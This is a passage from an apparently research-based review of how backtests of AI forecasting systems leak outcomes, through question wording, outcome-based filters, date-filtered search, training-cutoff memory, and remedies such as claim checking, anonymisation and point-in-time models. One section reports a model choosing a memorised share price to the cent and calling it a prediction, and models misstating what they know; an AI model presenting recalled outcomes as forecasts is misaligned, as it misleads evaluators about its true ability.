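Some of DeBERTa's success could be legitimate, because the wording also shows what kind of event the question is about, and some kinds happen more often than others. But that should help on the Metaculus and Manifold questions too, so most of the difference probably comes from how Daily Oracle's questions were written. Paleka and colleagues generated new multiple-choice questions with better instructions and a newer model, but this only partly solved the problem, since DeBERTa still got 55% of them right.

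*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder leak, found while building OpenForesight, a training set of questions with short answers such as a person's name. A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles. It was instructed not to reveal the answers, but over 40% of the questions that passed the first rounds of selection contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.

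Chandak and colleagues also tested how such leaks affect training. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, while the same model trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed became better. The first model had probably learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help with questions that don't contain it.

A text search can't find everything that a question gives away. To illustrate their method, Chandak and colleagues include a question about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording doesn't include the name, but it reveals that there will be a new prime minister. The forecasting system is given news only up to a month before the resolution date, so its first evidence of the change may be the question itself.

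Editing also cannot add questions that nobody wrote. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about the revenue of a company that no longer exists, so a question writer working from news articles would probably miss this question. Goel and colleagues used the same general method for FutureSim. They kept only 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, but their choice of events still depended on what Al Jazeera had reported.

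### Filters that use the outcome

Hindcast avoids this problem because its questions come from Polymarket, where people wrote them before the outcomes were known. But Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose among them. They wanted events that Reddit users had discussed, since an agent's use of evidence can't be tested on an archive with no relevant posts. For each of 3,427 resolved markets, they had a language model search the archive and judge how strongly the earlier posts supported the side that won. They kept only markets with strong support, then chose 216 of these with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers.

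Besides removing events that Reddit users ignored, the filter can also remove events they got wrong. Suppose Reddit users lean strongly one way on 200 markets and are right about 140 of them. If the filter keeps only markets where they favoured the winner, it keeps those 140 and drops the other 60. An agent that repeats the majority view on Reddit would be right 70% of the time across all 200 markets, but 100% of the time in the test. The effect in Hindcast was evidently much weaker, because the best agent was right only 72.8% of the time.

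However, the filter favours agents that search the web over models that don't search, which is the main comparison in Hindcast. When agents found evidence they rated as strong, searching raised accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points. Some of that gain may be due to the filter, which had removed markets where strong evidence pointed to the wrong outcome. Qwen3-32B, which rated the evidence for the filter, was also one of the nine models tested, and it had the largest relative gain from searching. That may be because it was the largest of the nine, but the filter may also have selected the kind of evidence that Qwen3-32B rates as strong.

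PROPHET has a similar filter. For each news article about a question, a language model estimates how much the reported event raised the probability of the answer that turned out to be right:

P(right answer if the event happens) − P(right answer if it does not)

A question enters the main set if at least one article scores above 0.7. Of the questions, 612 met this threshold and 43 did not. To check the method, Tao, Bai and colleagues gave a model the 20 highest-scoring articles for each question. Its Brier score improved by 0.084 on the main set and 0.018 on the other questions. It isn't surprising that the articles helped, because they had been picked for supporting the right answer, which a real forecaster can't do.

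Both teams could have checked for coverage without using the outcomes, by counting relevant documents about either side.

### Choosing questions without knowing the answers

To prevent deductions from the deadline, Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. In the numerical example, this rule removes the ten questions with 2034 deadlines. The question about Queen Elizabeth becomes usable after April 2026.

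An earlier paper by Paleka and others, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), used a version of this rule. It included questions from Metaculus and Manifold only if they had resolved between May and mid-August 2024 and had originally been due to resolve in that period. This left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed a quality check. The rule's main drawback is that it leaves fewer questions, especially about the distant future.

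FABench doesn't fully follow the rule. Some of its deadlines are as late as the end of December 2026, although all its questions had resolved by mid-September. Wang and colleagues give "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" as an example of a Polymarket question. Because the July set includes only markets that had resolved by 16 September, such a question could get in only if the answer was yes. They dropped only seven agent-written questions for being unresolved, so the bias in that part of the set is probably small. They don't report how many Polymarket questions they dropped for the same reason.

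The surest way to keep outcomes from influencing the questions is to write the questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents write questions in late September and early October 2025 about events due by the end of December. The agents started from news articles and company forecasts, but had to ask what would happen next. Of the 14,073 questions they drafted, 1,499 remained after checks for quality and duplicates. Only 29% resolved yes. Bosse and colleagues estimate from an expert's review of 100 questions that about 4% of the set was too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus.

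The drawback is that they had to wait until January 2026 to determine the answers, though only once for the whole set. They saved the web research that agents had done in October and later used it to test Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the research was complete.

FABench avoids the wait by using old calendars, markets that were open on the forecast date, and fixed rules for setting thresholds. For central banks, the threshold is the interest rate in force on the forecast date. For company earnings, it is the midpoint of the company's own guidance, if there is any. For films, it is the previous film's opening-weekend gross, which is where the $56.6 million in the *Moana* question comes from. These rules can produce questions that are too easy, and the calendars leave out unexpected events.

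A fixed threshold also doesn't stop the question writer from choosing events with the outcome in mind. About a quarter of FABench's agent-written questions, including those on sport, culture and geopolitics, were written by agents that could search the open web after the events had happened. The answers show no obvious bias towards things that happened. In the domains where agents had this access, 53% to 69% of questions resolved yes, compared with 73% in politics and 78% in technology, where the writers saw only earlier sources. But the share of yes answers can't show whether the agents chose events that were easier to predict.

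### Do the rankings survive?

One reply is that these faults don't matter much if the aim is to find out which model is best. Chandak and colleagues argue this about news that appears late, which makes some of their questions easier but should do so for every model. Paleka and colleagues accept that questions with obvious answers may leave rankings unchanged, but warn that some systems may exploit them more than others.

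The reply is valid for some comparisons. Dai and colleagues found that average performance on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions fell by about 22% between January 2020 and December 2024. If questions that gave away their answers were equally common throughout that period, they would have raised scores in every year, so they could not explain the decline.

It fails if only some models use the shortcut. In the numerical example, a third, more skilled forecaster might score 0.22 on the ordinary questions instead of 0.24, but answer 40% on the ten with distant deadlines because they don't use the shortcut. Their overall score would be 0.234, worse than the 0.216 of the less skilled forecaster who guessed how the tester had chosen the questions. A model trained on questions with the same fault would be especially likely to gain this advantage.

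Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair. People forecast whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 before anyone knew that the question would resolve early, so they could not have used that fact to infer the answer, as a model tested later could.

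## How does later information get into the documents a model is shown?

Many backtests let a model search today's web and rely on the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. Google and DuckDuckGo both offer such a filter, but it uses the date the engine has assigned to a page, and the text on the page may be much newer.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of later information getting past a date filter. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A search limited to earlier dates found a missile database first published in 2017, but its maintainers had since added launches up to 2023. The search also found a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside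 it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues note that comments and advertisements can leak later information in the same way.

Sometimes the date on a page is wrong. A page about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. A program that double-checks search results by reading the date on the page would have accepted it.

Other pages have no single date. Chai and colleagues point to Yahoo Finance's tables of past share prices, which keep the same address and gain a row every trading day. With no filter in place, they asked an agent for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 index on 23 January 2026. The preview of the first search result contained the figure, 53,846.87, and the agent copied it without opening the page.

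Even an omission can reveal the answer. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the date filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war.

### Revised figures and rankings

Revised statistics, as in the GDP example, can leak even through a data tool that returns only data for periods before the forecast date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, limits an agent's data tools this way and warns that the limit doesn't guarantee that they return the figures people had at the time. To get those figures, a tester needs a copy of each release as first published.

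Search rankings can leak later information even if every page is old and unchanged, because today's search engine decides which pages come first. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect, but can't prove, that later events caused these rankings.

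Search rankings that reflect later events could help a forecaster considerably. Suppose one columnist in a hundred predicts that a certain bank will fail. If it does fail, other sites link to that column and search engines rank it higher. A model that reads the top ten results then finds a warning that most people would have missed at the time.

### An audit of two search engines

To find out how common such leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They limited the results to dates before each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, then compared every page with the known answer and scored it from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4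 (reveals the answer). A score of 3 meant major leakage, enough to support a strong inference or settle part of the question.

| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leakage | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of the pages contained some later information. On Google, the share was 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025, presumably because publishers had less time to update the newer pages. A backtest with a recent forecast date should therefore leak less later information, but it will still leak some.

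The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people labelled 134 of the pages, and the model's scores matched theirs on 76%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Each question has about 100 pages, so if the model wrongly reported a revealed answer on one harmless page in 200, it would flag about 39% of the questions that had no page revealing the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks help, using 93 yes-or-no questions opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without documents and 0.242 with only clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that had leakage scores of 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108, a rise from 51 to 67 on the Brier Index.

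This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions that had a revealing page and showed the model about five leaky pages per question, without the 74 or so clean ones a real search would also have returned. The model that picked the leaky pages had access to the answers, so it may have included some genuine early predictions that were correct. A smaller average effect could still matter. If leaks improved the score by the same 0.134 on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would improve by 0.055, which is more than the 0.041 by which the best agent in ForecastGym trailed the market.

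### The 2024 dispute over superhuman forecasting

A dispute over date-filtered search began in September 2024, when Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system used date-filtered search, then discarded articles that obviously contained later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, gives the system's Brier score on 177 past Metaculus questions as 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, the system scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd.

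FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, criticised this report and three other papers in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It disclosed a conflict of interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if such simple systems were superhuman. It objected that later information had contaminated the backtest and that the result didn't hold up on other questions. Halawi had rerun the system on 324 newer questions, where it scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The language model may also have learned some of the original outcomes in training, so the rerun doesn't show that leaky documents caused the original result.

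FutureSearch criticized the live tournament study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which documents couldn't leak the outcomes, for a different reason. The study treated two sets of forecasts as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question and scored 0.25 would have counted as equally good.

The company later built Bench to the Future, with its store of saved pages. *AI forecasting in 2026* still doesn't accept backtests as proof that any system matches superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. More recent claims of parity come from ForecastBench, which uses questions that are still open. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those claims compare new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here too, because it sells superforecasters'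 predictions.

### Copying the crowd

Piggybacking, or copying human forecasts of the same question, is a separate problem because those forecasts are legitimate evidence if people published them before the forecast date. Since May 2023, for example, Manifold users have bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many have explained their reasons. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with another system, AIA Forecaster, in which showing the market price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between that model and an agent that could search.

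FABench blocks 14 prediction-market sites, but news articles may still quote their odds. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the crowd's forecast openly and scoring only its improvement on it. People on forecasting sites can see the crowd's forecast too, and their incentive is to beat it. With m for the market's probability, f for the model's and y for the outcome, one such score is

Edge = (1/N) Σ [(m − y)² − (f − y)²]

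Higher scores are better, and a model that copies the market's forecast scores zero. If the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 80%, the model gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. Raising the forecast from 70% to 80% therefore improves the score on average only if the true probability is above 75%.

Murphy's results show why this matters. On 200 market questions from ForecastBench, the agent saw the market price and reached a Brier Index of 83.8, but the price alone scored 81.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two competing systems that also saw the price, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored slightly below the price alone, but those differences were not significant either. The proposal is also limited because it needs a crowd forecast for every question, and because a thinly traded market is easier to improve on than a busy one.

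### Archives and old rankings

The safest defence against leaks is to use only text saved before the forecast date. A page that Common Crawl captured in June keeps its June text and sidebar even if the publisher later changes the live page. But the ranking can still reveal later information if a current search engine sorts the saved pages, as in Bench to the Future and BTF-2.

FABench ranks its archive with BM25, a formula that favours documents in which the search words appear often and gives more weight to rare words. The word counts come only from documents dated before the forecast date, so later events can't affect the order. In a 2018 archive ranked this way, a search for "wuhan" would bring up the virology institute only if it was prominent in articles of the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend this kind of simple ranking, but warn that it may return much worse results than a modern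 search engine.

A clearer drawback of the archive is that it lacks company and regulator pages. In technology, health and culture, searching the FABench archive raised the Brier Index by about 1.7 to 3.5 points, while searching both the archive and the screened web raised it by 4.0 to 6.3. The archive's protection against later information also has a small gap. Wang and colleagues chose its 684 Wikipedia articles to match the topics of the questions and their sources, so the choice of articles could reflect what happened later, even though the text is old.

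Strict timestamp checks also work well for sites with reliable histories. Wikipedia stores every revision with a timestamp, so FABench and Murphy's agent both use the last version from before the forecast date. Most sites keep no such public record, so a person or a program has to read the page to check for later information.

### Should the reviewer know the answer?

Because Chai and colleagues' filter is given the answer, it can wrongly flag an accurate prediction as a spoiler. Two days before the 2026 Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. Any forecaster could have read the article at the time, but the filter withheld it because it strongly implied the right answer. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would not have given away the answer.

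The evidence an agent finds can therefore depend on the outcome. Suppose seven of ten early articles predict that a film will be nominated, and the other three predict that it won't. In the extreme case, a filter removes every article whose prediction came true. If the film is nominated, the agent finds only the three articles that predicted it wouldn't be. If it isn't nominated, the agent finds only the seven that predicted it would be. Following the majority gives the wrong answer in both cases. A model trained under such a filter might learn to predict the opposite of whatever it reads.

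The real filter is much milder, and in the *Bugonia* case the agent found similar predictions elsewhere. Chai and colleagues argue that removing too much usually means only that the agent runs a few extra searches, whereas one missed leak can give it the answer. In one case, the filter let through a search result dated 2019 about the film *Hoppers* leading the box office in mid-March 2026, which answered a question about that week's chart.

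FABench's reviewer isn't shown the answer, so it lets an early prediction through whether or not it came true. It removes leftover sidebars before judging a page and withholds pages whose timing is unclear, whereas Chai and colleagues' filter lets such pages through. When Chai and colleagues repeated the Nikkei question with the filter on, one agent found an undated LinkedIn post that gave the index's close on a different day as 54,110.5, and used that number as its answer.

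The tools also respond differently when an agent tries to open a withheld page. Chai and colleagues' system returns a message that access is restricted, which could be a clue. FABench returns the same error for withheld, blocked and missing pages.

Paleka and colleagues raise another problem that neither design solves. Suppose an article reported in June that a merger was off, and its publisher later rewrote it to announce the merger. Any filter should remove the new version, but then the model doesn't see the misleading June version either. Forecasters at the time had to cope with that version, so the filtered web may make forecasting look easier than it was.

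### How much gets past the reviewers

FABench's reviewer model withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages it checked. To test its consistency, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, and the two decisions matched on 95.7% of them. Only 14 pages, or 0.5%, passed the first review but were flagged for later information in the second. This test may miss errors that the model makes both times.

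In *OracleProto* (2026), another framework for testing forecasters on past questions, a language model found later information in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in the 1,000 other results they checked.

| Filter | Leaks that got through | Legitimate material removed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Time Machine, search results | 2 of 122 kept (1.6%) | 4 of 124 (3%) | Labellers who did not know the filter's decisions |
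| Agentic Time Machine, opened pages | 0 of 95 kept | 14 of 109 (13%) | The same |
| Murphy's agent | 21 of 1,375 kept (1.5%) | 577 of 1,931 (30%) | A different language model |
| OracleProto | 137 of 10,000 kept (1.4%) | Not measured | A language model and people |
| FABench | 14 of 3,087 reviewed (0.5%) | Not measured | The same model with more reasoning |

These rates can't be used to rank the filters, because each audit defines a leak differently. A low rate per page can also mean a much higher rate per question. In Murphy's audit, 14 of the 76 questions that involved web searches had at least one suspect result. In FABench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's searches led to about 250 page reviews per question, so a 0.5% miss rate would let through roughly one page with later information per question.

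A page containing later information matters only if it affects the forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) therefore proposes checking the claims in a model's answer and, if any rely on later information, having the model write a new answer from verified evidence. In a test on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts, combining these checks with search worked better than using either alone, judged on both leakage and accuracy.

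Wang and colleagues estimated how much leaked pages affected scores by comparing screened web search with the archive. Agents that used only the archive gained an average of 2.7 index points over answering without documents, about four fifths of the 3.4 points they gained with both sources. So leaked web pages can't explain most of the benefit of searching. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, screened web search alone beat the archive alone by an average of 0.9 points. Some of that lead must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks, so missed leaks probably added less than a point. But if a perfectly screened web would be less useful than the archive, leaks could account for more than 0.9 points.

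## Can a model forecast as if it did not already know the outcome?

Screening documents does not remove what a model learned in training. Asking only about events after the training cutoff would avoid this problem if stated cutoffs were reliable.

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the date may not account for data collected later, such as users' preferences between answers. The instructions that a product adds to each conversation can also contain newer information. One version of Anthropic's Claude had a cutoff of November 2024, but the instructions on the company's chat site reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

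Asking a model about its cutoff doesn't reliably show whether an outcome was in its training data. When Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, it responded that it had no record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

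### Stated and measured cutoffs

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recent models' knowledge of financial facts is. It used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that became public that month, such as an interest-rate decision. Models answered without access to documents. A model usually does better on months that its training text covers well, so the researchers fitted its monthly scores with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. They recorded the first month at the low level.

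| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
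| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None published | June 2026 | 17 October 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed above its low level for about three months after its stated cutoff. This estimate is uncertain, because repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from March to June for when the model reached that level. The timing matters for Forecast-Dojo, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the best agent, because all the test events had closed by the end of May. Some of its lead over other models could therefore come from memory.

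GPT-6 Astra's measured month comes before FABench's forecast date of 1 July, which is mildly reassuring. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of FABench's leading models, is more doubtful because it reached its low level on economics and policy questions only in August. If Wang and colleagues tested the same version, it may have been trained on some of July's outcomes.

Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data. A tester who relied on the first date could include test questions about five months of events that the training data covered. Half of the ten models in FinCutBench have no published cutoff.

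A measured boundary isn't a guarantee either, because a model may still know individual facts from after that boundary, even though its measured knowledge there is low. The release date remains the safe choice, unless the developer later changes the product's instructions, but it leaves fewer usable questions. For GPT-6 Astra, using the release date instead of the stated cutoff excludes four months of events.

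### Correct answers that the model says it doesn't know

A tester could try to make older questions usable by dropping those whose answers the model reports knowing. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For each fact, the researchers first asked a model to choose the right value from three or four options. In separate prompts, they asked it to choose both a value and a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing.

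A model can easily get some of these answers without memory, because many figures barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy without the figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also gave rate rises, cuts and holds equal weight. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing would score about 27%.

GPT-5 got 76% of these right but reported knowing only 38% of the full set. It was still right on 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. For facts from before its knowledge cutoff, that figure was 75%, compared with 33% for later facts. A backtest that drops only the questions the model reports knowing would therefore still be badly contaminated.

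The researchers also told the models to assume it was the end of the month before each fact and to answer as they would have on that date. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When told it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 chose $55.51 as Intel's closing share price at the end of January 2021 and labeled the answer a prediction. The price was correct to the cent, so a backtest would count it as an excellent forecast.

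These denials need not be deceptive. A model may remember a number well enough to pick it from four options but not well enough to state it unprompted. Other models claim more knowledge than their accuracy supports. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed knowledge of dates up to early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives a cutoff of December 2023.

### Telling the model to forget

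A declared date like the one in FinDendro is easy to add, but it is the weakest remedy for remembered outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The researchers reasoned that models able to do this would score about equally well on both groups.

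Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers might have been in their training data. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. A likely reason is that elections and wars get far more coverage, so models memorize them better.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference, although about 98% of the reasoning they wrote with the instruction in place did not refer to later information. That share was slightly higher for the three models trained specifically to reason than for the other six (98.8% against 98.2%), but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067). A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

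The before-and-after comparison is open to challenge because the two groups contain different questions. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly might do worse on the later group, because those questions resolve at least two years after January 2023, while the earlier ones resolve within about 16 months of it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove more generally that such comparisons can't separate leakage from skill or from a model's better knowledge of recent times.

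Li and colleagues have stronger evidence from comparing two models on the same questions. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024, and they place DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Neither a difference in question difficulty nor one model being better overall can explain this reversal.

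DeepSeek-V3.2 may have remembered the outcomes, or it may only have known more of that autumn's news. Either would break the instruction not to use anything from after 2022. The weak point is the model's cutoff, which DeepSeek has never published, according to Qian and colleagues.

Other tests also show that instructions aren't enough. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that models often rely on later knowledge even under an explicit date limit. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found the same for economic and financial data. They also argue that once a model has seen an outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory, so nobody can tell from the answer how well the model would have done without the memory.

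### Checking each claim

A stronger remedy is to have something other than the forecasting model check for information from after the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* introduces a system called TimeSPEC that does this. First, a model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervisor program then splits the reasons into single claims and searches for the date each became public. If a date is vague, the program uses the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

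If any claim is too recent, the model runs different searches and writes new reasons, which the supervisor checks in the same way. A last step produces the forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

The researchers also wanted to know how much the leaked claims mattered, since one decisive leak is worse than several irrelevant ones. They ran the model repeatedly with different subsets of its claims and measured how far each claim moved the forecast. For this they used the *Shapley value*, the average change a claim makes over all the orders in which the claims could be added. If φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a claim that is too recent and 0 otherwise, then

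leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Suppose three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is too recent. The leakage is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, even though only one claim in three leaked.

The main test used 1,942 Autocast questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models. With date-filtered search and no checking, Qwen3.5-35B had 13.1% leakage and a Brier score of 0.146. With TimeSPEC, leakage fell to 1.8% and the Brier score worsened to 0.161. For Claude Sonnet 4, leakage fell from 4.7% to 0.8% and the Brier score worsened only from 0.158 to 0.161. Some of the lost accuracy had come from leakage, but the checks may also have removed good evidence. TimeSPEC also adds several rounds of searching and checking to each forecast.

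TimeSPEC catches leaks from documents better than leaks from memory. On 827 other questions, which resolved after all the models' cutoffs, any real leak had to come from the web. Leakage on these questions was 17% to 19% with search alone and 3% to 4% with TimeSPEC.

Memorized information can influence a forecast without appearing in a claim. A model that has memorized who won an election can support its forecast using only true facts published before the vote, and every one of them will pass. The final step keeps unchecked claims out of the prompt, but it can't remove anything from the model's weights. The clean reasoning that Li and colleagues found suggests this is a real weakness, and a leakage score based on written claims won't detect it.

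### Hiding names and dates

If a model can't tell which company or event it is reading about, it can't recall the outcome. Glasserman and Lin (2023) applied this idea to news headlines in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They used a program to remove each company's name, including shortened forms and abbreviations, and other terms connected to the company. They then compared trading on a GPT model's reading of the original headlines with trading on its reading of the anonymised ones.

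Anonymising the headlines improved the trading results, even for the period covered by the model's training. If remembered outcomes had been the main influence, hiding the names should have made the results worse. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, take this as a sign that distraction can outweigh lookahead. The model's general opinion of a famous company may have drawn its attention away from what the headline said. Because anonymising affects both distraction and memory, a difference in score doesn't show how much of the original result came from memory.

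*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) warns that even when a company's name is masked, models can recognise it from context and recall how its shares performed. For example, a description of a phone maker in California with a new tablet is enough to identify Apple.

*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes *entity neutering*, in which a language model removes identifying details from a text in repeated passes. Some researchers also paraphrase the whole text, according to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), while others just insert placeholders such as "FIRM_1". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead replaces the details with similar ones from another text. The result should read more naturally than text full of placeholders, but the forecasting model could recall facts about the borrowed names.

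A program that hides the source more thoroughly is likely to remove more useful information too. *Anonymization and Information Loss* uses transcripts of company conference calls held after the models' cutoffs. The outcomes of these calls were not in the models' training data, so a drop in predictive power after anonymisation must come from lost information.

Anonymising questions about events usually removes too much information. Without names and dates, the GDP question would become "Will growth in some country in some quarter exceed the previous figure?" An agent couldn't search for evidence, and nobody could give a useful answer. Anonymisation suits tasks in which a model judges a text, such as a headline or an earnings call, that already contains most of what the model needs.

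### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the names in and try to cancel the memory while the model is writing its answer. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, after giving every candidate a score. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice at each step. One run has the financial data for the decision. The other has no data, only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring up whatever the model remembers. FinCAD then combines the two sets of scores:

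corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose a model can answer only "buy" or "sell". With the data, it scores them 2 and 1, which gives a 73% probability of buying. From memory, it scores them 3 and 0, because it recalls that the shares went up. With α at 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, so the probability of buying falls to 50%.

An automatic search tries different wordings of the instruction for the memory run. It keeps the one that gets the model to recall most accurately whether a company's shares rose or fell in the quarter after a given date between 2005 and 2015. FinCAD then sets α separately for each company and date. It has the model complete a sentence about which way the shares went, and subtracts more when the model is more confident than it usually is about that company. If the model is equally confident about a company on every date, FinCAD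 treats this as a general opinion and subtracts little.

The researchers had five fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trade shares in five very large companies. The correction reduced the most affected model's average returns in the 2010–2020 backtest by 67.1%. It hardly changed the three larger models' results for 2025, which was after the models' cutoffs. In a separate test of eleven models, the correction brought the backtest ranking closer to the 2025 ranking, raising the rank correlation from 0.779 to 0.846, a modest improvement for so few models.

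A fall in backtest returns doesn't show that FinCAD removed the right amount, because nobody knows what the models would have earned without their memories. If the data and the memory both point to a rise, a large α penalises the correct conclusion along with the recalled one. A web filter that removes accurate predictions because they came true poses the same danger. The stable 2025 results are some reassurance, but FinCAD is designed to subtract less when the model has no memory of the date.

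The method also requires about twice the computation, and it needs access to a model's raw scores, so outsiders generally can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. On general reasoning tests, four of the five models lost no more than 1.7 points on average, and the fifth lost more.

### Models whose training stops in the past

The strongest remedy is to train the model only on text that predates the outcome. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve point-in-time models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. They selected pages by the date on which Common Crawl saved them. A page saved in 2015 can't report the events of 2016, though it may have been written as early as the 1990s.

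Teaching such a model to follow instructions is harder, because people or newer models write most of the usual training examples. Yan and colleagues had a modern model turn each year's pages into questions and answers. To stop it from adding later knowledge, they allowed only content from the page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program rejected any pair that broke the rule. The modern model could still influence which parts of a page became questions, but this lets in much less later knowledge than free writing would.

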